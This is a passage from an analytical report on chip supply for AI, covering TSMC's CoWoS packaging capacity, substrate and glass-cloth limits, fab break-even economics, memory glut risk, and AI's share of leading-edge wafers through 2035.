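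The original version of CoWoS uses an interposer made entirely of silicon. The interposer in a newer version, CoWoS-L, is mostly a resin-based material, with small silicon bridges only where neighboring chips exchange a lot of data. This makes large packages easier to build. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher, expected CoWoS-L to make up 75% of TSMC's CoWoS by the end of 2026.

### Why packaging was so scarce

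Few products needed CoWoS packaging before 2023, so TSMC had little capacity when demand for accelerators rose sharply. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Almost no CoWoS capacity could be switched from other products, so additional capacity had to come from new lines. According to TechPowerUp, TSMC roughly doubled capacity in both 2024 and 2025, but customers still wanted far more than it could supply.

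TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so the figures below come from analysts and suppliers. The last two columns use the midpoint of each range.

| End of year | Wafers per month | Added during the year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 23,000 | 160% |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 33,000 | 87% |
| 2026, forecast | 120,000–140,000 | 60,000 | 86% |
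| 2027, forecast | At least 200,000 | 70,000 | 54% |
| 2028, forecast | 260,000 | 60,000 | 30% |

The 2026 forecast comes from TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026), the 2027 forecast from Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026), and the 2028 forecast from Sina's *台积电考虑提高CoWoS封装价格* (2026). The 2028 figure is the least certain, and 정 described it as only under discussion.

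On these numbers, the growth rate held steady in 2026 and will slow sharply in 2027 and 2028, because TSMC will add about the same number of wafers each year to a much larger total.

Forecasters have predicted a slowdown before and been wrong. In 2025, DIGITIMES expected TSMC to have capacity for only 88,000 wafers per month by the end of 2026, with growth of 26% and little risk of a shortage. TSMC will probably have almost 50% more capacity than that and still not meet demand. Packaging machines arrive less than a year after TSMC orders them, so it doesn't have to order most of its machines for 2028 until 2027. The figure for 2028 is therefore weak evidence of how fast TSMC could grow if customers wanted more.

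The shortage was easing only slowly in 2026. According to TrendForce, investors in June expected the gap between supply and demand to shrink from 20% to 10% by the end of the year. But *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that CoWoS was still in short supply in September. In October, TSMC was considering a price increase of up to 20%.

A 20% increase in the price of a CoWoS wafer would hardly affect demand, because it would add about $180 to the cost of an accelerator that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. A wafer sells for about $10,000, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Wafer ASP Reportedly Nears 7nm* (2026). In *TSMC and advanced packaging surge fueled by NVIDIA*, Castellano expected Nvidia to need 678,000 wafers for 7.4 million GPUs in 2026, or about 11 GPUs per wafer.

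### Why packaging lines are quicker to build than fabs

The wiring on an interposer is much coarser than the patterns on a leading-edge chip, so CoWoS doesn't need EUV machines. It relies on simpler equipment for cleaning, coating, bonding and grinding. TechSpot names GPTC and Scientech as likely suppliers of cleaning and other wet-process machines. More firms can make this kind of equipment than can make EUV mirrors.

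Delivery times for packaging and testing machines have lengthened, though, from three months to six, according to Sina. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reports waits of up to eight months, and in July Chen reported at least seven to nine. Even nine months is shorter than the 12 to 18 months that Edelman and Ho allowed for the machines in a fab upgrade.

Packaging plants can also be built faster than leading-edge fabs. TSMC bought a display factory in Tainan from Innolux in 2024 and planned to start small-scale packaging there by the end of 2025. It could hardly have turned the factory into a 2 nm fab that quickly. According to Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, the site has room for 40,000–50,000 wafers per month, though TSMC meant to use part of it for other kinds of packaging. Suppliers told DIGITIMES that TSMC is also building nearly all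 its new plants in round-the-clock shifts (*傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢*, 2026).

Packaging plants take longer to build outside Taiwan. TSMC broke ground on one in Arizona in 2026 and plans to open it by 2029. Until then, many of the wafers TSMC makes in Arizona will probably have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

Testing could limit output even when there are enough packaging lines. Sina reports that the final test of a Blackwell chip takes about four times as long as that of a chip from the H100's generation, and that Rubin's may take seven times as long. A chipmaker that ships as many Rubins as it did Blackwells would therefore need about 75% more testing capacity. But Rubin does almost nine times as much 8-bit computing as an H100, so the testing time per H100e would be about a fifth lower than for the H100 itself.

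### Outside packaging firms and Intel

Companies other than TSMC can do some of the packaging. Firms that package and test chips for others, such as ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States, were expected to add capacity for 50,000–60,000 wafers per month in 2026. That would bring the industry's total close to 200,000, according to TrendForce.

Not all of that capacity can replace TSMC's. *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion* (Zeng, 2026) reports that ASE has mostly taken over the final steps, such as mounting the cut pieces on substrates, and describes doing the whole process as a source of future growth. DIGITIMES expected only about 8% of high-end cloud accelerators in 2025 to use CoWoS-like packaging from outside firms. *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, 2026) reports that these firms have also run short of capacity and raised prices.

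Intel offers a different method called EMIB, which embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate, under the edges of neighboring chips. Intel therefore doesn't need to make a large interposer on a round wafer to hold all the chips. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges to help deliver power to the chips above.

Intel is promoting EMIB-T for custom AI chips from companies such as Google and Amazon (AsiaAI.FYI, *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage*, 2026). *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that when an analyst asked about this competition in July, Wei answered that TSMC's CoWoS capacity was "extremely tight". In October, he said he knew of no other company mass-producing packages as large as TSMC's. Wei has an interest in saying so, but Intel has yet to show that it can make such packages in large volumes.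 A customer that chose EMIB in 2026 would have several years to prove the technology before the 2030s.

### What larger packages do to output

Package sizes are usually given as multiples of the reticle limit, the 858 mm² that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. TSMC's largest packages in volume production are 5.5 times the limit, and it is developing versions 9 and 14 times the limit, according to 张. The 14-reticle version should arrive in 2028 with about 10 compute dies and 20 HBM stacks.

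Larger packages mean fewer per wafer, but each one does more computing:

computing per CoWoS wafer = packages per wafer × compute dies per package × computing per die

The next table shows how these effects combine. It assumes square packages and 3 mm of unusable space around the edge of the wafer. Die counts for the smaller packages are scaled down from the 14-reticle version.

| Package size | Packages per wafer | Compute dies per package | Compute dies per wafer |
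|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 reticles | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| 9 reticles | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| 14 reticles | 3 | 10 | 30 |

Increasing package size from 5.5 to 14 reticles cuts the number of packages per wafer by 70%, but the number of compute dies by only 25%. The number of compute dies falls because large squares leave more of a round wafer unused.

Larger packages reduce the number of dies that fit on a wafer, but better chips more than make up for the loss. If computing per die improves 1.35× a year, a wafer of 14-reticle packages in 2028 would hold 37% more computing than a wafer of 5.5-reticle packages in 2026. If TSMC also doubles its capacity over those two years, it could package 2.7 times as much computing, compared with 3.6 times if packages stayed the same size. The actual increase should fall between these figures, because many packages in 2028 will still be smaller than 14 reticles.

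Yield is a further problem with large packages. TSMC has reached 98% on its 5.5-reticle packages, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*. If such a package has a total of 12 logic dies and HBM stacks, and every failure comes from attaching one of them badly, then a package with 30 would have a yield of about 95% at the same failure rate per attachment. Each failure could waste 10 expensive logic dies and 20 HBM stacks. Large packages also warp more as they heat and cool, so the actual yield could be lower.

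Nvidia had planned to put four dies on a single interposer for Rubin Ultra, but changed to two interposers with two dies each. Counterpoint Research's *Foundry Monthly Intelligence Report, April 2026* (2026) attributes the change to size limits, warping, cost and scarce CoWoS capacity. Chip designers can therefore choose smaller packages when large ones use too much capacity, although data then has to travel farther between some of the dies.

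### Packaging on panels

Rectangular panels can waste less space than round wafers. TSMC calls its version CoPoS (chip-on-panel-on-substrate). A 510 by 515 mm panel, a common size in the industry, has 3.7 times the area of a wafer but could hold 16 square packages, each 14 reticles in area, while a wafer holds three. That is over 40% more packages per unit area. The gain depends heavily on the panel's dimensions. A panel 310 mm square would hold only four of these packages, about the same number per unit area as a wafer.

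TSMC is aiming for pilot production of CoPoS, its panel-based packaging technology, in mid-2027. TrendForce expects full mass production in 2028 or 2029, with Nvidia's Feynman chips as the first product. Counterpoint Research thinks Feynman will probably stay on CoWoS in 2028 because CoPoS is taking longer to develop. Mass production seems more likely in 2029 than in 2028, since TSMC has to learn to handle large panels that warp easily, and many of its machines only take round wafers. CoPoS could still be mature by the early 2030s, when it would matter most.

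### Whether substrates and glass cloth will run short

Nearly all these methods need a substrate under the finished package, and EMIB makes the substrate harder to produce because Intel has to embed bridges in it. Substrate makers build up layers of copper wiring and an insulating film called ABF around a stiff core. The core contains glass cloth, which keeps the substrate from expanding and warping as the chips heat up. The Japanese firm Ajinomoto makes nearly all the ABF, and another Japanese firm, Nittobo, makes most of the low-expansion glass cloth.

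Some evidence suggests a substrate shortage in 2026, but it is limited. Zeng reported rising substrate costs, and an analyst on TSMC's October call listed ABF, HBM and packaging among the possible limits on AI chip supply. Higher prices are consistent with a shortage, but they don't show that a lack of substrates is delaying accelerator production.

Demand will grow quickly. A 14-reticle package needs roughly 2.5 times as much substrate area as a 5.5-reticle one. Larger substrates are also more likely to contain a defect. If 90% of the smaller substrates work, only about 77% of the larger ones will work at the same defect rate per unit area.

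Substrates and glass cloth could therefore limit accelerator production for a year or two, especially if Nittobo expands cautiously, but they are less likely to do so throughout the 2030s. New lines for these materials cost far less than leading-edge fabs, and other glassmakers have a strong reason to enter the market if prices stay high.

### Whether packaging will set the pace after 2030

Until about 2030, packaging has to grow faster than total wafer production because AI is taking a larger share of the wafers. If leading-edge capacity grows 20% in a year and AI's share of it also rises by a fifth, accelerators need 44% more packaging. That is more than the 30% growth forecast for 2028, so another packaging shortage is possible if TSMC doesn't raise its plans. Server processors will also compete for CoWoS. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*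 (Yang, 2026) reported that Morgan Stanley expects them to take more of it in 2027.

Once AI's share levels off, packaging only has to grow as fast as wafer production. If TSMC adds 60,000 CoWoS wafers per month in both 2029 and 2030, its capacity will reach 380,000. To grow 15% a year from there, it would have to add 57,000 in 2031, slightly less than in 2026, and 100,000 in 2035. If AI's growing share had already forced TSMC to expand to 500,000 by 2030, it would have to add 75,000 in 2031 and about 130,000 in 2035. The 2035 figure is nearly twice what TSMC may add in 2027, but it would have eight years to reach that pace, with help from outside firms and perhaps by using panel-level packaging.

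Chipmakers can add packaging lines in about half the time they need to build a new fab, so packaging is unlikely to limit the growth of accelerator output for long after 2030. It could do so for a year or two if a new generation of very large packages had poor yields or if substrates ran short, but logic and memory production are more likely to be the constraint.

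## Whether producers will keep investing through the risk of a glut

A chipmaker that approves a leading-edge fab in December 2026 will probably start selling chips from it between late 2029 and late 2031. If AI companies need fewer chips by then, the chipmaker still has to pay for the fab.

### How a half-empty fab loses money

Suppose, in round figures, that a fab costs $25 billion and can make 25,000 wafers a month. The chipmaker spreads the $20 billion cost of the machines over five years and the $5 billion cost of the building over 20, which comes to $4.25 billion a year. Staff and maintenance cost another $1 billion a year, however many wafers the fab makes. Each wafer uses $3,000 of materials and sells for $30,000.

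| Capacity in use | Price per wafer | Yearly revenue | Yearly costs | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $30,000 | $8.1 billion | $6.1 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 80% | $30,000 | $7.2 billion | $6.0 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 50% | $30,000 | $4.5 billion | $5.7 billion | –$1.2 billion |
| 80% | $20,000 | $4.8 billion | $6.0 billion | –$1.2 billion |

The fab breaks even at about 65% of capacity. Closing it when output falls below that would lose more money than running it, because the chipmaker would still owe the $5.25 billion of fixed costs. The chipmaker is therefore better off selling at almost any price above $3,000 a wafer, which is why prices can fall so far in a glut. A glut does the most damage in the first five years, because once the machines are paid off, the same fab makes $2.8 billion a year even when it is half empty.

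Memory prices swing more than logic prices, and memory profits rise and fall with them. Micron (2026) reported revenue of $41.5 billion for the quarter that ended in May 2026, up from $9.3 billion a year earlier, while its production costs rose only from $5.8 billion to $6.4 billion. If revenue returned to $9.3 billion and costs stayed at $6.4 billion, gross profit would drop from $35 billion to about $3 billion.

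### How cautious chipmakers are

TSMC plans to spend a record $60–64 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to 张. The company says it is too early to give a figure for 2027, but analysts expect $75 billion on average. Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion and UBS expects $90 billion.

TSMC could afford to invest more. It is investing roughly 35% of its 2026 revenue, which should reach about $176 billion, compared with about half in 2021. At the 2021 ratio, it would be spending $88 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC spent less than half of its operating cash flow on capital investment and held $126 billion in cash and securities. It is holding back partly because its suppliers haven't built enough machines for it to buy more.

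TSMC sends staff to American data center sites to check that construction is on schedule and that power is available. Patel said that TSMC also prefers to give capacity to Amazon's ordinary server processor, Graviton, over Amazon's AI chip, Trainium, because it expects steadier growth from processors.

Patel said that some suppliers plan for only half of what their customers need, but even small cuts compound along the supply chain. If Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and Zeiss each plan for 10% less than their customers ask for, Zeiss ends up preparing for about two-thirds of what the AI companies want. Elon Musk has similarly complained about how fast Samsung, TSMC and Micron are comfortable expanding: "That rate is much less than we would like." *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* (van Gerven, 2026) suggests that chipmakers learned this caution from earlier booms and busts.

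Musk and the AI companies would benefit from overbuilding, and customers tend to order more than they need during a shortage, so their complaints don't prove that chipmakers are too careful about adding capacity.

Shareholders can discourage expansion too. In March 2026, Micron said it would spend more than $25 billion in its fiscal year, while analysts had expected $22.4 billion. According to Bloomberg's *Micron's Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026), the news overshadowed a generally upbeat forecast. Micron later raised the figure to $27 billion and projected $45 billion for the following year.

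### How buyers take on some of the risk

Chipmakers will build more if customers share the losses from a glut. Nvidia takes on some of this risk by placing non-cancellable orders at TSMC, and Micron has gone further with its own customers. *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes 16 contracts that Micron signed with customers including four of the largest cloud companies. The contracts run from 2026 to 2030 and are "take-or-pay", meaning the customer pays for the agreed volume even if it doesn't want the chips.

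The contracts also set a ceiling and a floor on prices. The ceiling is roughly the mid-2026 market price. The floor should give Micron a gross margin above the low-60s percent it earned in the best quarter of any earlier boom. Customers have backed their promises with $18 billion in deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit.

That $22 billion is about 30% of what Micron plans to invest over two years. It makes the fabs that open in 2027 and 2028 much safer investments, but it helps later ones less because the contracts end in 2030. A fab that Micron approves in 2027 might have only a year of sales under those contracts. To support construction for the 2030s, customers would have to sign new contracts by about 2028, before they know how much AI will earn.

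Companies throughout the supply chain have now made large commitments. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, though these cover energy and other items as well as chips. *The AI Shortage That Could Become a Glut*, from the AI-assisted news site The Culled Criterion, puts Nvidia's obligations to its suppliers near $390 billion. Nvidia and the cloud companies would therefore take much of the first loss if demand collapsed. But a contract protects a chipmaker only if the customer can pay, and the chipmaker may prefer to renegotiate with a struggling customer rather than sue one it will need later.

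Governments also carry some of the risk, through subsidies that help producers whether or not customers keep their promises. Over nine months, Micron received $3.0 billion in government incentives, equal to 15% of its capital spending. A US law passed in 2025 raised the tax credit for chip factories to 35% of the investment for projects that start construction by the end of 2026. In the fab example, a 35% credit would lower the break-even point from 65% of capacity to about 46%.

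### What happened in the last two memory downturns

Memory makers cut investment within months when prices fall. SK Hynix reduced its capital spending from about 17 trillion won in 2018 to 13 trillion in 2019 and 10 trillion in 2020. In October 2022, a few months after prices started to fall, it said it would cut the next year's investment by more than half. Micron's capital spending fell from $12.1 billion in its 2022 fiscal year to $7.7 billion in 2023.

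Equipment sales took years to get back to their earlier peaks. Lam Research depends heavily on memory makers, so its quarterly revenue gives a rough idea of the timing.

| Downturn | Peak | Low | Back above the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | $3.1 billion (second quarter of 2018) | $2.2 billion (third quarter of 2019) | Third quarter of 2020 |
| 2022–2023 | $5.3 billion (fourth quarter of 2022) | $3.2 billion (second quarter of 2023) | Third quarter of 2025 |

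Recovery took a little over two years after the first fall and almost three after the second. Lam also sells to logic makers, and US export controls hurt its sales to China from late 2022, so memory makers don't account for all of the second fall.

While some companies cut back, Samsung kept its capital spending at about 53 trillion won in 2023, the same as in 2022, even though its chip business was losing a lot of money. A rich company can get ahead of its competitors by investing through a downturn. TSMC more than doubled its capital spending in 2010, after the financial crisis. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are all far richer in 2026 than they were then, so they could afford to keep building through a short slump.

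### Shortage until 2030 or a glut by 2028

Forecasters disagree about whether the next memory glut is close. Investors were starting to worry about oversupply in July 2026 (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*). Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are all adding capacity that will arrive in 2028 and 2029, when growth in demand for HBM may be slowing (Castellano, 2026, *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks*). Howell also raises the risk of overcapacity (2026, *Beyond the Memory Cycle*).

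The memory makers expect a shortage rather than a glut. SK Hynix has forecast a shortage until the end of 2030. In June 2026, Micron said it couldn't see when supply would catch up with demand, and its chief executive expects the shortage to get worse in 2027 and 2028, according to The Culled Criterion.

Castellano's main example, Samsung's new $34 billion plant, is weaker than it looks because, as Castellano himself explains, the plant will stack and package HBM from June 2028 but won't make any DRAM. The planned DRAM fabs are better evidence. On current plans, they seem to expand memory supply about as fast as Omdia expects demand to grow, which is around 19% a year.

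Small differences in demand growth can decide whether memory makers face a shortage or a glut, and nobody can forecast AI spending well enough to know which it will be. Suppose memory makers can meet 85% of demand at the end of 2026 and supply grows 19% a year. If demand also grows 19% a year, the shortage never ends, but if demand grows 10%, the shortage is over by the end of 2028 and every new fab after that adds to a glut.

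Memory makers could go through a large fall in prices and still have good reason to build. According to The Culled Criterion, TrendForce expects memory prices to start declining in 2027 or 2028. But Micron's gross margin was about 85% in mid-2026. If its prices halved and its costs per chip stayed the same, the margin would still be about 69%, higher than in any earlier boom. Memory makers would stop building if they saw unsold chips piling up and customers trying to get out of contracts.

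### The fall in chip shares

Investors became much more nervous in the autumn of 2026. The main index of American chip shares fell 15% in October and 12% in November, the first time since 2008 that it had fallen more than 10% in two consecutive months (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). By the end of November the index was 35% below its June peak, though still up 33% for the year. Technology shares fell again on December 4, Xinhua reported.

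The fall in chip stocks only partly reflected doubts about demand for AI. International Business Times' *Chip Stocks Bleed as Nvidia Crisis Drags Nasdaq Lower* (2026) lists weaker forecasts for spending on accelerators among the causes, along with a leadership crisis at Nvidia, lawsuits against memory makers and high bond yields. Nvidia's shares lost 25% in November, while Broadcom's, which also depend on AI chips, lost less than 1%.

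Spending plans had hardly changed by early December. TSMC's board approved another $40.9 billion of capital spending on November 10, as 钛媒体's *台积电批准409亿美元资本预算，用于长期产能扩张* reported, and the company broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on December 4. These are weak signs of confidence, because TSMC had planned both well before the shares fell. Changes in its 2027 budget would be a better indication of its confidence.

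The buyers were also still spending heavily. In late October, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expected to spend a combined $720–740 billion in 2026, almost the same as they had forecast in July. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. The companies expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the total will probably reach $1 trillion.

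Over the 12 months to September, the four companies had $62 billion of cash left after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta spent more than they brought in during the last quarter. If the four companies' spending keeps growing faster than their profits, they will have to borrow more, and nervous investors could then slow data center construction, which they couldn't do in 2024. TSMC doesn't need to borrow, so falling share prices would affect it mainly through its customers' orders.

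### What continued growth would cost

Costs in the 2030s depend on how many chips the industry is making by 2030. Suppose output in H100e grows 1.7× a year until then, near the most that fabs and EUV machines seem to allow. Chips become 1.4× more energy-efficient each year, so output in gigawatts would grow about 1.2× a year, from 28 GW in 2026 to 60 GW in 2030. At Patel's $50 billion per gigawatt, buyers would then be spending $3 trillion a year.

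The factories cost much less than the data centers. Logic capacity for one gigawatt of chips a year costs about $5 billion, based on the figures in the fab example. The memory capacity would cost about $4 billion, judging by SK Hynix's expected costs for its first Yongin fab. With packaging, the total is roughly $10 billion. The table is also based on the assumptions that chipmakers spend 10% of the value of their existing plants each year on replacing and upgrading machines, and that world output grows 5% a year in dollars from about $120 trillion in 2026.

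| | Doubling every year: 2031 | Doubling every year: 2035 | Growing 30% a year: 2031 | Growing 30% a year: 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made, in gigawatts | 86 | 357 | 56 | 41 |
| Buyers' spending | $4.3 trillion | $17.8 trillion | $2.8 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
| Share of world output | 3% | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| Chipmakers' investment | $320 billion | $1.3 trillion | $60 billion | $45 billion |

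(Growth here means growth in H100e, and chipmakers would have to make much of the investment one to three years before the year shown.)

If production doubled every year, buyers would be spending about a tenth of world GDP on AI data centers by 2035. If the hardware lasts five years, they would need about $10 trillion in yearly revenue to cover its cost, before paying for electricity or staff. To reach that by 2035, the leading AI companies' revenue would have to grow 67% a year for nine years, from about $100 billion in 2026. That rate is far slower than their growth in 2026, but they would have to sustain it for the whole period. Revenue of $10 trillion would equal about a sixth of what the world's workers earn today, which is possible only if AI does a large part of the economy's work.

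Chipmakers' investment of $1.3 trillion in 2035 would be about 11 times what TSMC, SK Hynix and Micron together planned for 2026. But it would be only 7% of what buyers would spend that year, so buyers who could afford the data centers could also afford to pay for the fabs. Shortages of machines and skilled workers would limit expansion before a lack of money did.

A glut could begin while computing power was still growing quickly. In the 30% case, output in H100e would grow by 30% a year, but the industry could make fewer chips each year because chips improve faster than that. AI companies would still get almost four times as much new computing in 2035 as in 2030, but their demand for wafers would slowly shrink, leaving chipmakers almost no reason to build. AI companies have to raise their spending every year to fill even the 10–15% more wafers a year that TSMC could comfortably add.

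### If a bust comes around 2030

Several risks could coincide around 2030. Many of the fabs that chipmakers approved during the shortage will be reaching full production, Micron's contracts will be ending, and AI companies will have to show that they can pay for several years of very heavy spending.

A bust would first make accelerators cheap, because chipmakers would keep their lines running to cover fixed costs. AI companies that still had money could then buy more computing than they had expected. The shortage would come later. The table shows one possible path for leading-edge wafer capacity, based on how long equipment orders took to recover after the last two memory downturns.

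| Growth in wafer capacity | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 | 2034 | 2035 | Capacity in 2035 (2030 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bust | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 2.0 |
| Bust in 2030 | 8% | 3% | 5% | 12% | 10% | 1.4 |

In this example, machines that chipmakers ordered before the bust still arrive in 2031, but very few arrive in 2032. Orders recover during 2032 and 2033, and chipmakers use the new machines to fill buildings they had left empty. By 2035 they are short of buildings, because they started building so few in 2030 and 2031.

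The industry would have 28% less capacity in 2035 than without the bust. If computing per wafer still improved 1.35× a year and AI's share of wafers stayed the same, fabs running at full capacity would produce about 6.5 times as much computing in 2035 as in 2030, rather than nine times. Output would grow by an average of 1.45× a year instead of 1.55×. If chip designers also cut research, and computing per wafer improved only 1.25× a year, output in 2035 would be 4.4 times its 2030 level.

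How quickly supply recovered would depend on what the suppliers kept during the slump. At the peak of the pandemic boom, ASML could meet only about half of the demand for its machines. It then prepared to expand its factories when customers needed more machines, and van Gerven reports that it was using those preparations in 2026. If ASML and Zeiss kept their trained staff and new buildings through a slump in the early 2030s, growth could pick up within two or three years. If they let specialists go, they would have to train new ones before expanding again, and the shortage would probably last beyond 2035.

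A glut limited to memory would do less harm to AI. Bank of America estimates that memory makes up about 35% of AI infrastructure spending, as Lichtenberg reports. If memory prices halved, the same budget would buy about 20% more complete systems, as long as logic and packaging could keep up. The danger is that memory makers might respond by cutting investment, and cuts in 2029 could leave accelerators short of HBM again by 2032 or 2033.

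## What growth remains once AI has taken most leading-edge capacity

How long AI companies can keep taking leading-edge capacity from phones, PCs and other products depends on how much they already use. Estimates of AI's share of leading-edge logic range from 12% to more than 70%, mostly because they count different things.

### AI's share of each input

In March 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply went to the four largest accelerator designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) in 2025. They used over 90% of CoWoS packaging and HBM, but only about 12% of the wafers made on 3 nm to 5 nm processes. The estimate took four steps:

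1. Epoch AI divided TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer, then scaled up the result to include other manufacturers. Fabs make logic dies months before the accelerators ship, so the relevant wafers date from roughly September 2024 to August 2025. There were 3.2–3.5 million of them.
2. It measured HBM in dollars, based on Micron's estimates of the market ($18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025), and got about $32 billion for the relevant 12 months. For CoWoS, it filled in the months between year-end estimates of capacity.
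3. It converted each designer's sales into wafers, packaging and memory, using die sizes, yields and the memory on each chip. For Nvidia and AMD, it added the chips and parts that went into inventory.
4. It repeated the calculation many times with inputs picked at random from plausible ranges, and reported the median.

Most of these inputs are estimates, because TSMC doesn't publish wafer prices and Nvidia doesn't publish unit sales. But the gap between 12% and 90% is far too large for errors in those estimates to explain.

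Hardly anyone else buys HBM or CoWoS packaging, so the four designers would have taken nearly all of both even in a glut, and their high shares don't prove that either was scarce. The shares do show where AI companies had other customers to outbid. There were almost none in packaging, but HBM makers could still convert lines that made ordinary DRAM, and other products were using almost nine-tenths of logic wafers.

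In the same month, Patel said that phones and PCs had no more capacity to give up. That seems to contradict the 12% figure, but it refers to later wafers, newer processes and more kinds of chips:

| When fabs made the wafers | Processes | Chips counted | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to August 2025 | 3 nm to 5 nm | Accelerators from four designers | About 12% |
| 2026 | All leading-edge | Accelerators only | 17–22% |
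| 2026 | All leading-edge | All the main chips in an AI data center | About 43% |
| 2027, forecast | 3 nm only | All of Nvidia's chips | Over 70% |

The second row extends Epoch AI's figure using measured growth in computing, as explained below. The third multiplies the roughly 28 gigawatts of AI chips added in 2026 by Patel's 61,000 logic wafers per gigawatt, which gives 1.7 million of about 4 million wafers. That share is close to the latest published figure, from 80,000 Hours in October 2026, of about half of the most advanced capacity. The last row is a SemiAnalysis forecast mentioned in the interview.

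The two figures for 2026 differ by more than a factor of two. Nvidia also makes processors, switches and network chips, most of which are moving to 3 nm along with Rubin. Those chips explain part of the gap, but they probably don't need more wafers than the accelerators. Patel's figure for wafers per gigawatt may therefore be too high, in which case AI has more room to grow than the 43% figure implies.

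For the next year or so, Patel is probably right about logic. TSMC is sold out, chip designers need more than a year to move to a new process, and the 2 nm process suited only phone chips in early 2026. But he also expects Apple, which has most of the 2 nm capacity in 2026, to have about half in 2027 and far less after that. AI will take much of what Apple gives up. Phone sales are falling too, and SemiAnalysis projected a drop from about 1.1 billion phones a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027. But most of that drop is in cheaper phones, few of which use leading-edge chips.

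AI will also have less capacity to take over from phones. New processes used to start with phone chips, and accelerators followed a year or two later, but Patel expects the first customer for the A16 process to be an AI company.

### A gain that AI can make only once

If AI's share of TSMC's logic wafers rises from 12% to 60%, accelerator makers get five times as many wafers even if TSMC adds no capacity. If their wafer supply grows 50% a year this way, AI's share goes from 12% to 18%, 27%, 41% and 61%, so the fivefold gain is used up in about four years.

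Growth in AI computing output drops as soon as AI's share of wafers stops rising. Suppose total wafer production grows 25% a year and computing per wafer improves 1.35× a year. While AI's share rises 50% a year, output grows 2.5× a year, matching the recent pace. The year after the share stops rising, output grows 1.7×, even though fabs expand and chips improve as fast as before.

A slower rise in AI's share would spread the gain over more years but wouldn't make it larger. If the share rose only 20% a year, the same fivefold increase would take almost nine years, and growth would be 2.0× a year.

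Nobody knows how high AI's share of leading-edge wafers will go. TSMC wants a mix of customers and favors the makers of ordinary processors, and some phone and PC buyers will pay a lot for a better chip. If AI data centers eventually take 80% of leading-edge wafers, up from 43%, their share will have grown 1.9-fold. The share for accelerators alone would triple if it rose from 19% to 60%. The remaining gain is probably two- to threefold, and growth of 50% a year would use it up between 2028 and 2029.

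However, AI can take logic wafers that quickly only if there is enough HBM. On the earlier estimate, HBM output grows about 38% a year until 2030. Computing per logic wafer improves about 1.35× a year and computing per gigabyte of HBM about 1.25×, so the accelerators from one wafer need about 8% more HBM every year. HBM output can therefore support about 28% more AI logic wafers each year. If total wafer production grows 20% a year, the share going to AI data centers rises from 43% to only about 55% by 2030. The memory shortage would slow AI's growth in the late 2020s but leave some logic capacity for AI to take over in the 2030s.

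### Using older fabs

AI companies could also use fabs that are no longer at the leading edge. In his interview with Dylan Patel, Dwarkesh Patel argued that the world has about as much 7 nm capacity as 3 nm capacity, roughly 150,000 wafers per month. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip, does about a third as much 16-bit computing as its newer B100, but some of that difference comes from design improvements that engineers could apply to 7 nm chips. Even if each wafer provided only half as much computing, he suggested, the old fabs might add 50 or 100 gigawatts.

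Dylan Patel's main objection was that data moves slowly between chips, which matters when a model is split across many of them. DeepSeek split one of its models across 160 GPUs. Data moves at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in a rack, and about a tenth of that between racks. Nvidia also designs each generation for different number formats. The A100 was built for 16-bit numbers, while Rubin is mainly for 4-bit and 6-bit ones.

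His main evidence is the 20-fold gap between two Nvidia generations, Hopper and Blackwell. But both are made on nearly the same process, as he pointed out. The gap therefore shows how much networking and system design matter, and is weaker evidence about 7 nm. Engineers could use some of Blackwell's improvements in a new 7 nm chip, such as putting several dies in one package, which Huawei already does.

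The stronger objection is that there aren't enough old wafers. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, all the 7 nm capacity in the argument would make about 33 gigawatts of chips a year, well short of 50. The best 7 nm-class process at SMIC, China's leading foundry, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, according to Epoch AI. That is about half as many as TSMC fits on the process for Rubin, and accelerators will have moved to still denser processes by 2030. If a 7 nm wafer then gives a quarter as much computing as a wafer from the newest processes, converting every 7 nm line in the world would add less than a tenth to AI computing output, or about two months of growth.

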